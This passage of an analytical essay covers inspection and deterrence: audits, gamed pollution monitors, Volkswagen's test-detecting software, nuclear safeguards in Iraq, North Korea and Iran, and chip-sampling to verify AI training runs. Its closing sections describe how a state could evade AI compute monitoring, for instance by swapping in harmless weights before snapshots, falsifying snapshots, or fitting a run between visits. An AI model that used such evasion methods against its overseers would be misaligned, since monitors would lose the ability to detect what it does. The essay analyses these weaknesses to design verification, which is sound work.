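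But people also give too much weight to rare gains, which is a common explanation for why they buy lottery tickets. When detection is very likely, a successful violation is a rare gain. In the earlier break-even case, the chance of detection was 95 percent and the prize was worth 19 times the loss. If leaders treat their 5 percent chance of escape as 10 percent, the gamble seems to offer an expected gain equal to the loss they risk. So the bias could weaken deterrence when inspectors have achieved a high detection rate.

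Severe penalties also do little to make people expect to be caught. In an experiment by Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), enforcers chose higher detection probabilities when sanctions were higher, but potential offenders did not expect them to. An inspectorate that has improved its checks may need to show people that it has done so.

### After an audit

*The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits* (Mittone, 2017) describes how tax compliance in laboratory experiments drops immediately after an audit. Tax researchers call this the "bomb-crater effect", after soldiers under heavy fire who are said to have hidden in fresh shell craters, believing that another shell was unlikely to land in the same spot.

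*Misperception of chance and loss repair* (Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, 2007) discusses two explanations for why taxpayers may evade more after an audit. They may commit the gambler's fallacy and believe that a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first. As more tax periods pass without an audit, they expect one again and comply more. Alternatively, they may evade to win back what the audit cost them. The remedies would differ, since telling taxpayers that each audit is drawn independently could correct a false belief but would not remove the wish to recover a loss.

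Mittone doubts that either explanation is satisfactory. Participants in the experiment who updated their beliefs according to the rules of probability judged the chance of an audit correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a misperception of chance.

Whether a state is right to believe that one inspection makes another less likely soon afterwards depends on the inspection schedule. With a fixed quota of five visits spread at random over ten periods, a visit in the first period lowers the chance of one in the second from 50 to 44 percent, so a state that relaxes after the first visit has reasoned correctly. If each period's inspection is drawn independently, the same reasoning is wrong because a visit doesn't change the chance of another.

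Studies outside the laboratory more often find that compliance rises after an audit. One possible reason, discussed in *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper, 2022), is that real taxpayers learn the tax law from the auditor, whereas participants in an experiment already know the rates and penalties. Drivers also become more careful after punishment. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020), which uses speed-camera records for more than a million cars, finds that a ticket cut the rate of speeding by a third and reoffending by 70 percent, and that higher fines added little.

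### Larger penalties in the field

Several other field studies find that larger penalties alone have little effect. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned households in Fresno, California, to have water rules enforced by in-person inspections or automatically through smart meters. Automation raised the share of households punished from 0.1 to 14 percent and cut violations by 17 percent, while higher fines had little effect. *Regulation enforcement*, a study of mining from 2004 to 2009, reports that mines did not become safer when penalties rose but the inspection rate stayed the same. Accidents fell once inspections also increased.

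Larger fines sometimes deter people even without a higher chance of detection. In Finland, speeding fines depend on the driver's income once the speed passes a certain threshold. Kaila (2026) found that fines about 200 euros larger reduced reoffending by 15 percent over the next six months. The effect was short-lived and came mainly from high earners, who faced the largest fines.

Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a reform in Queensland, Australia, that raised all speeding fines in July 2022. For drivers 11 or 12 kilometers per hour over the limit, the fine rose from 183 to 431 Australian dollars and the penalty points from one to three. Drivers who accumulate twelve points within three years can lose their license. Reoffending in this group fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13 percent. It did not fall comparably at other speeds, where only the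 fine rose. Fines rose by different amounts across the groups, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the points, but an even larger dollar increase at higher speeds had no clear effect.

Penalty points deter drivers because they accumulate, so each further offense brings a driver closer to losing their license. A state that needs only one violation never builds up a record of offenses in this way.

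The extra points also gave drivers more reason to avoid blame. Queensland sends a camera fine to the car's owner, who can name someone else as the driver. After the reform, owners named someone else more often for offenses that now carried extra points, but only when a mobile camera took the picture. Those cameras may photograph a car from behind, while fixed cameras show the driver's face. A heavier penalty can therefore reduce the chance that inspectors identify the culprit.

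### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Researchers need a second measurement that covers unwatched periods to find out whether violators wait for them. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data for this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to check whether counties meet federal limits on airborne particles. Many of these monitors ran only one day in six, at about half the cost of daily operation, and the EPA published the dates a year ahead. A county that exceeded the limits faced stricter rules for its factories and could lose federal highway money.

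A satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured how much sunlight airborne particles blocked. Zou used its readings around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level through the five days without monitoring and dipped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Weather and traffic could hardly produce that pattern, because neither follows a six-day cycle.

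Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. These places included the areas around monitors that ran every day and more than 800 sites that measured pollutants without a legal limit, mostly on the same six-day schedule. When 490 sites closed, a gap of 2.1 percent around them disappeared. Pollution there rose on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it on other days.

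The 1.6 percent gap is small, and if ground readings followed the satellite's, a county's official average would have been only about 1.3 percent too low. But counties gamed the schedule when they risked a penalty. The gap exceeded 7 percent after months when particle levels were above the annual standard, and it vanished when they were far below it.

Local governments probably contributed to the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 percent more likely to start one on a monitored day. Monitoring influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in Zou's data. Plants' ability to shift production between days also mattered. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which can do this because they use only about 60 percent of their capacity. Coal-fired power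 plants often run around the clock, so shifting production would be costly.

More frequent monitoring left less opportunity for gaming. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at the ones far from any daily monitor. Monitoring on random dates would be another remedy, but the filters require field and laboratory work that is hard to organize at short notice. A random calendar drawn up in advance might leak, since local governments have an interest in the results.

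Local governments may also switch a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to stop working when officials had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 US monitors, they found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Random monitoring dates would not prevent this, because a local government can see the forecast before deciding whether to switch the monitor off.

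### Visits that taught vendors how to cheat

In Chile, more frequent inspection backfired. The government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, each September, when the fish reproduce. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the fisheries authority to vary how often and how predictably inspectors visited street markets. The study covered markets in 70 municipalities. Because vendors were unlikely to admit to illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for hake.

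Many vendors went on selling hake from under the counter. Others kept it on ice and claimed it was from August, when sales were still legal. Inspectors' visits were ineffective when they followed a predictable schedule. Unpredictable, less frequent visits reduced sales substantially, even when the researchers counted hidden and frozen fish. More frequent visits let vendors learn the inspectors' routine faster and hide the fish better.

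This seems to contradict the laboratory result that frequent checks work best. The results probably differ because Teodorescu's participants could only choose whether to cheat, while the vendors could also improve how they cheated by learning from each visit what inspectors looked for. The compounding formula assumes a constant detection rate, but in these markets the rate seems to have fallen as checks accumulated. A state that hosts inspectors for years can learn in the same way, without building a replica of their equipment.

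### Passing every test

A violator that can tell when it is being tested can comply only during tests, even without knowing their dates in advance. In September 2015, the EPA accused the carmaker Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and ran the emissions controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

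The cars passed official tests for the same reason every time, so their good record was almost no evidence of their emissions in traffic. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which avoided the weakness of the laboratory tests.

Survey evidence suggests that drug tests miss much of the doping in elite athletics. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 2,000 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and that year's Pan-Arab Games. They estimated that 43.6 percent of athletes at the championships (with a margin of error of about four percentage points) and 57.1 percent at the games had doped in the past year. Fewer than 1 percent of drug tests at the championships were positive.

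The survey protected athletes by making individual answers uninformative. Each athlete thought of a birthday that the researchers did not know. Depending on the date, the athlete answered either a harmless question about the birthday, to which about half of people would say yes, or the question about doping. About two in three got the doping question. If π is the share who doped, the expected share of yes answers is

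(1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)π

so researchers can calculate π for the group without knowing who confessed. An estimate of 43.6 percent corresponds to about 46 percent answering yes.

A common criticism of the method is that respondents may misread the instructions or answer carelessly. Random answers pull the estimate toward 50 percent, so they would inflate it if fewer than half of athletes had doped. But if only 20 percent of athletes at the championships had doped, nearly 80 percent would have had to answer at random to produce the published figure. A group of about 22 percent who always said yes would also produce it, but innocent athletes had little reason to do that. Guilty athletes who said no would make the estimate too low. Ulrich and colleagues examined such possibilities and concluded that they had probably not overestimated doping.

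The survey covered a whole year, while a test can find only what is still detectable on the day, so the gap between their results does not directly measure how often tests miss doping. An athlete who knows how long a substance stays detectable can time doses to pass test after test, so those passes will not be independent.

### Governments facing one large decision

Zou's study and the Chilean trial both support the assumption that violators exploit a schedule they can predict. Zou's results indicate that they also need a strong incentive and the ability to change their behavior at short notice. A violation that must run continuously for months is harder to pause, more like a coal plant than a sawmill, so a state might gain little by trying to avoid particular inspection days. It could still look for a method that inspectors miss or a place they do not visit.

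It is much harder to learn from this evidence how likely a government is to attempt a decisive violation. The local governments in Zou's study are the closest comparison, but issuing a pollution warning on a convenient day is easy for them and carries almost no risk. Most of the people in these studies faced modest penalties and had another chance to comply afterwards. Researchers can measure reoffending among drivers because there are many drivers and many offenses, but they have no comparable sample of governments that could have changed the balance of power with a single violation.

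Governments also decide differently from individuals in an experiment. Their staff can calculate the odds, which may correct some of the errors that individuals make, but a small group of leaders can ignore that advice. The experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger. A treaty that relied on the average response of drivers or taxpayers would not protect against a single government that responded differently.

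## What nuclear inspection shows about single and repeated violations

A few governments have had to decide whether to build nuclear weapons in secret while inspectors were visiting their countries. Their decisions are the closest available cases to a state weighing a single decisive violation. The designers of nuclear inspections also argued from the start about how many times a cheater would have to risk detection.

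### Many points to hide

Melman (1958) gave an optimistic early answer in *Inspection for Disarmament*, a volume of studies on whether inspectors could enforce a ban on making large missiles. He estimated that a state would need 200 to 400 missiles to devastate a large country, and that each would take about 400,000 hours of labor. A secret program would therefore occupy 20,000 to 40,000 people for two years. Melman made the compounding argument without the formula, reasoning that evasion would have to succeed "at many points simultaneously" while inspectors needed to cover only a few of them.

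The volume includes a chapter by Herbert Solomon on sampling, and Melman suggested sampling the alumni lists of technical schools to find out what people in crucial occupations were doing. He also wanted inspectors to combine several methods, because each has different limitations.

Melman's historical evidence was less encouraging. Under British rule in Palestine, a Jewish underground army made and smuggled weapons for about twenty years, using workshops that in some cases had a hundred or more workers. The British searched roads, ports and houses but, by Melman's account, found no more than 1 percent of the illegal arms. He attributed this to popular support for the underground, against which technical inspection was "of little avail". All the workshops were protected by the same population's refusal to talk.

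The case also shows that a single detection may achieve little. If searchers can expect to find 1 percent of many thousands of weapons, they are practically certain to find some, but the other side keeps about 99 percent. The British already suspected that the workshops existed, and finding another cache did not disarm anyone.

Melman hoped ordinary citizens would report violations to an international inspectorate. In a poll described in the volume, 80 percent of Americans and about half of Britons said they would report secret weapons work in their own country. William Evan, who designed the poll, cautioned that such answers may not predict behavior. The leaders of the underground in Palestine told Melman they knew of no proven British agent in their organization.

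Melman also asked three teams to devise ways of evading inspection. All three found secret production very difficult. One concluded that the best chance was to hide existing weapons while the inspection system was still being set up, and Melman agreed. A state that does this needs no secret factories and has far fewer things to hide. The Soviet Union had similarly warned in May 1955 that states could evade international control and accumulate atomic weapons secretly.

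### Sampling an opponent

In *Arms inspection*, a survey of the debate, Finkelstein (1962) describes random sampling as an accepted technique for checking food, drugs and factory output. In arms inspection, however, a violator may try to "beat" the sample. Finkelstein quotes the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who warned that a state could violate with impunity once inspectors had used up their samples for the month or year. The state could even create suspicious evidence on purpose to make inspectors use up their samples. Dresher was analyzing the same weakness as a game at about that time.

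One American proposal would have applied sampling to whole territories. Each country would divide itself into zones and declare the weapons and forces in each. The other side would help choose which zones to inspect, and inspectors would enter more zones as disarmament advanced. The plan would also need a way to prevent secret movements between zones.

Suppose a country has 20 zones and inspectors open a new one at random each year, always finding whatever is hidden there. Over three years, they would have a 15 percent chance of finding a stockpile hidden in one zone. If the country had spread the weapons over ten zones, they would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least some of them. The single stockpile would have an even chance of staying hidden for ten years, which may be much longer than the state needs.

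### Three inspections or twenty

The number of inspections became a central dispute in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Seismic stations could record underground explosions, but experts could not always distinguish them from small earthquakes, so the Western powers wanted to send inspectors to the site to settle doubtful cases.

Finkelstein reports that the Soviet Union would accept no more than three such inspections a year. The Western powers first demanded twenty, then offered a quota of twelve, or 20 percent of the underground events above a certain size, up to a limit of twenty. Finkelstein also cites comments by Halperin and another arms control expert, Donald Brennan, on how hard it was to judge the practical difference between three inspections and twenty.

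The difference depends heavily on the number of tests. Suppose that 60 unexplained events occur in a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that an inspection always identifies a nuclear test:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 43% |
| 12 | 20% | 91% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Twelve inspections are nearly as good as twenty at catching a state that conducts a series of ten tests, but a state that conducts only one test has a two-thirds chance of escaping detection even with twenty inspections. A 20 percent chance of detection deters a state only if a successful test is worth no more than a quarter of what the state would lose if caught.

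Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would also have missed some tests. After aircraft and ground teams had narrowed down the site, inspectors would have had to drill for radioactive debris. According to estimates given to Congress in 1960, a complete search for a 1.7-kiloton explosion 1,200 feet down would take 63 holes, compared with ten deeper ones for a 20-kiloton explosion. If an inspection identified a test only half the time, twelve inspections would have a 10 percent chance of catching a single test and a 66 percent chance of catching at least one of ten tests.

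A state that wants a simple nuclear weapon may need only one test, or none. The United States tested its plutonium design once before using it in 1945, and it dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having done a full test of it. Supporters of a modest quota could argue that a militarily useful violation would take a series of tests, but this is much more plausible for a country refining advanced warheads than for one building its first bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out well over 1,500 tests between them.

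The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where they were easier to detect from a distance, but left underground testing legal.

### One bomb's worth of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, defines its goals around a single violation. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, inspections are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of this material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

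A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The agency's timeliness goals specify how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. They depend on how close the material is to use in a weapon:

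| Material | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | One year |

These goals are an early version of the response window, but they may not always leave enough time to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, so a monthly check could come after the components were finished.

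The IAEA also distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in a short time, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a year or so. Frequent checks are better suited to detecting abrupt diversion, while protracted diversion calls for a material balance over a longer period, for the reasons given earlier about dividing balances.

When the material is in separate containers, inspectors can use a simple formula to decide how many to examine. Let N be the number of containers, d the number a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity, and β the chance of escape that inspectors will tolerate. If they examine a share n/N of the containers, all d empty ones escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

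n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

This is the compounding formula turned around, with the emptied containers in place of repeated violations.

Take a store of 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four of them to obtain 8 kilograms. For a 90 percent chance of detection, β is 0.1, and inspectors need to examine 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 88 containers. In its inspection criteria, the IAEA has used detection probabilities of 90 percent (high), 50 percent (medium) and 20 percent (low). The sample depends strongly on how much each container holds:

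| Plutonium per container | Containers to empty (d) | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 50% | Sample for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 180 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 88 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.5 kg | 16 | 27 | 9 | 3 |

*Number of containers to examine in a store of 200.*

If one container holds enough for a bomb, inspectors have to examine 180 of the 200 to have a 90 percent chance of detecting tampering. Sampling saves a great deal of work only when the state must tamper with many containers.

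Under the earlier condition for deterring a single violation, even the medium level is enough only if the prize is no larger than the loss from being caught. A first nuclear weapon could well be worth more than that loss to a government that feels threatened. The lower levels are easier to justify where seals, cameras or later inspections provide further checks on the same material.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a falsified container when they examine it. The state could take 40 grams from each of the 200 containers instead of emptying four, and still obtain 8 kilograms. Every container in the sample would then be falsified, but inspectors would notice only if they could measure a 2 percent loss. They therefore need to combine quick measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few.

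Large plants that process material in bulk are even harder to inspect. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the annual balance has a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability, the balance would reveal the loss of one significant quantity only about 6 percent of the time. A loss would have to reach about 260 kilograms, enough for more than 30 weapons, before the balance revealed it 95 percent of the time. Such a plant has to rely mostly on cameras, seals and knowledge of the pipework to protect against the theft of one bomb's worth.

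### Iraq between inspections

In 1972 Iraq accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, under the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting. By 1990 inspectors were visiting Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel, and they found it in place each time.

During the 1980s, however, Iraq built a large secret program to enrich uranium, mainly with electromagnets that separate the isotopes. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. More visits to the fuel store would not have helped, because a fuel check had practically no chance of revealing the magnets. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave them much wider powers.

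After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash program to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its declared fuel, which contained enough for roughly one weapon. It planned to take the fuel between inspections and have a weapon by about April 1991. Inspectors found all the fuel in November 1990 because Iraq had not yet diverted it. The bombing of Iraq in January 1991 ended the attempt. Iraq disclosed the plan in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programs, defected.

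The crash program is the closest known case to a state exploiting an inspection schedule for one decisive violation. If inspectors come every six months and a state needs three months to divert material, it can start just after one visit and finish before the next. If inspectors instead made two visits a year at random times, a three-month diversion would meet at least one visit 39 percent of the time, and with twelve random visits a year, 95 percent of the time. Fixed monthly visits would certainly fall within the three months, though perhaps not early enough.

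Iraq might have failed anyway, because extracting the uranium and building a working weapon in a few months would have been very hard. Nobody can know whether the next inspection would have come in time. The threat of exposure was also unusually weak because Iraq was already under United Nations sanctions and faced a large military coalition. Detection could add only a limited further penalty, while a bomb might have seemed like a way to survive.

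The IAEA responded to the hidden program by looking beyond declared material. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can join to give inspectors more information and access to more places. It also began regularly using environmental samples, which can contain tiny particles from unreported nuclear work.

### Ninety grams of plutonium

In North Korea, a few measurements exposed a false declaration within months. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first report that May, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

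Inspectors could test this account because plutonium carries a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, after which it starts to build up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

e^(0.0485t) − 1

or 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, the ratio would have been the same everywhere.

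Samples from the North Korean plant pointed to several plutonium separations over a period of years, rather than a single one. The plutonium and the waste also did not match, as they should have if both came from the same operation. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but could not determine whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

A few checks worked here because the violation had left evidence in several places, and North Korea could not easily change that evidence afterwards. It probably had not realized how much inspectors could learn from traces of dust. To test its cover story beforehand, it would have needed the same laboratory methods as the inspectors.

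North Korea still built a nuclear weapon after inspectors detected its violation. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how the reactor had operated. An agreement with the United States froze the plutonium program later that year, but North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The warning in 1992 had given other governments years to respond, and they used some of that time to negotiate the freeze.

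### Iran after June 2025

Iran shows how one event can remove many checks at once. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* similarly says the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

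Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety reasons. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA (2025) told its Board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. Inspectors had to stop again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026.

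Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), again from 12 to 15 September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, so inspectors learn nothing there about the missing stock. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that these were the only inspections in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

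For the rest, the IAEA depends largely on commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried. Dawn reports that the agency and Western powers believe most of the material is still intact, but the IAEA cannot confirm the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts.

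Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Under the monthly goal for highly enriched uranium, there would have been about 17 checks on the stock between June 2025 and mid-November 2026, but none took place. The same two causes, war and the refusal of access, prevented every check and eliminated the cameras and seals that might have served as a backup.

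Inspections in other countries cannot fill this gap. Worldwide, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But only checks that could detect a violation in Iran affect the chance that it goes undetected.

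In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Even before the bombing, inspectors could not say how many centrifuges Iran had or give credible assurance that it had no undeclared nuclear material.

Returning inspectors could measure whatever uranium Iran showed them, but this would not fully close the gap because they have lost what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that links one measurement to the next. If one significant quantity, only about 42 of the 440.9 kilograms, were missing, Iran could blame the bombing, and inspectors might struggle to disprove it.

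The IAEA reports that it cannot verify the uranium stock, but none of this is evidence that Iran has diverted it. Iran argues that military threats make normal inspections impossible. The Associated Press reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. A state that fears an attack may consider it dangerous for inspectors to know where its uranium is. But the chance of detection has fallen, whatever Iran's reasons are.

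### Detection in time to respond

Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control negotiator, gave the best-known standard for judging such a system. In 1988, when the US Senate was considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, he said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

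This standard allows inspectors to miss small violations, which is reasonable if small violations change little. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden missiles would hardly have affected the balance. But a first weapon may be militarily significant for a state that has none.

By Nitze's standard, routine inspection failed against Iraq's hidden program, because the program was detected only after Iraq had lost a war. North Korea is harder to judge. Inspectors found its false declaration years before its first nuclear test, but it had already produced the undeclared plutonium, and the response only delayed the weapon.

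Governments can be slow to respond even after a formal finding of non-compliance, such as the one the IAEA's Board made against Iran on 12 June 2025. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes how the Board then postponed a mandatory follow-up step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. The four countries proposed a resolution to take that step in September 2026. The delay may have been wise diplomacy, but it would be far too long if a violation had to be answered within a few weeks.

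These cases cannot provide a detection rate. Of three attempts described here (Iraq's enrichment program, its crash plan and North Korea's false declaration), routine inspection exposed one. Even if they were a random sample of all attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

The known cases are not a random sample. Historians know about Iraq's plans because it lost a war and later had to disclose them. The record would omit any violation that nobody has discovered, which would make inspection look better than it is. It would also omit any government that considered cheating but decided the risk was too great, which would make inspection look worse than it is. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind exist.

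A single case can still disprove a general claim. Iraq's clean inspection record at Tuwaitha was accurate for the declared fuel but gave no evidence about the rest of the country. Its crash plan shows that at least one government was prepared to take a large risk by relying on the gap between two inspections.

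## Sampling checks within one training run on declared chips

Iraq hoped to build a bomb in the months between two inspections. A large training run is harder to fit into such a gap because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run is a single violation, since a government decides on it once, but it leaves traces on every chip it uses. Inspectors who know where the chips are therefore have many chances to find it, and the overall probability of detection can rise with each check.

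### Snapshots from random chips

Later plans for sampling AI training build on the design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit assumes a covert adversary in Aumann and Lindell's sense and proposes monitoring the specialized chips that large training runs need.

Training a model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, step by step. Each chip in a run holds some of them in memory. At random moments, software built into the chip would briefly freeze it, copy those weights to the owner's storage and save a hash of them. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

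Inspectors would regularly draw chips at random from a register of all the chips the state owns and examine them in the data center or at a neutral site. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes of model weights and look for tampering. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a record of the training that led to those weights.

The physical inspection matters because a government with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its built-in protections. Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip in ways the owner would struggle to hide. Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, since one chip from each forbidden run is enough.

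### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a state owns C chips, each of which can do a operations a day, and that a run becomes illegal above H operations. A run that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip took part in it with probability H/(aTC). The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If chips save f snapshots a day on average and inspectors come every T_m days, a chip in the run has at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The chance that one inspection finds evidence is therefore

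q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

To find evidence of the run with probability p, inspectors must examine s chips at each visit, where

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × T_m/T

This is the compounding formula solved for the number of checks, with q in place of ε. The last factor spreads the checks over the length of the run.

Take a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the threshold in a US executive order that the government revoked in 2025. It would occupy 4,030 Nvidia H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the state owns 100,000 of these chips, 4 percent of them take part. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a visit every 30 days, 95 percent of the participating chips hold a snapshot, so q is 3.8 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detection, inspectors need to examine about 59 chips over the year, or five a month. Shavit gives nearly the same figure, 60, and calculates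 the number for runs of other sizes:

| Operations in the run | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year if the state owns 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

*Inspections needed for a 90 percent chance of detection.*

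Each inspection in the worked example has less than a 4 percent chance of success, but any of the 59 could detect the same violation. Few other measures would add as much deterrence for as little work as more inspections. Another 59 would raise the chance of detection to 99 percent, and 59 more would raise it to 99.9 percent. With all 177, the earlier condition for deterrence would hold for a prize worth up to 999 times the loss from being caught, instead of nine times.

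However, if there were a 20 percent chance that the state could falsify snapshots on every chip without leaving a trace, the chance of detection would again be at most 80 percent.

A state gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent even when the run takes a hundred times as long. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. Chip sampling has an advantage here over nuclear accounting, where a thief who takes a little at a time can hide the loss in measurement error.

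Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, perhaps on their government's orders, so inspectors would have to treat all the companies' chips as one stock. Shavit estimates that detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

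### Finding the run before it ends

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring for a decisive violation. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by halving the threshold in their calculations, which doubles the number of inspections.

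The guarantee also allows detection to come as late as a month after the run ends, when the state already has the model. In the worked example, the chance of detection is only about 68 percent halfway through the incriminating part of the run.

A state in a hurry could use all 100,000 chips for the run and finish the incriminating part in 15 days, possibly between two monthly visits. About 77 percent of its chips would then hold a snapshot, so five inspections would almost certainly find evidence, but too late to stop the run. The state would have to suspend all other work on those chips, and its customers would probably notice.

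Shavit suggests catching runs early by setting the threshold at a fraction of the limit and inspecting continually. A threshold a tenth as high would require about 600 inspections a year instead of 59. The treaty would also have to require states to declare these smaller runs, because otherwise evidence of one would not show a violation.

### The record behind a snapshot

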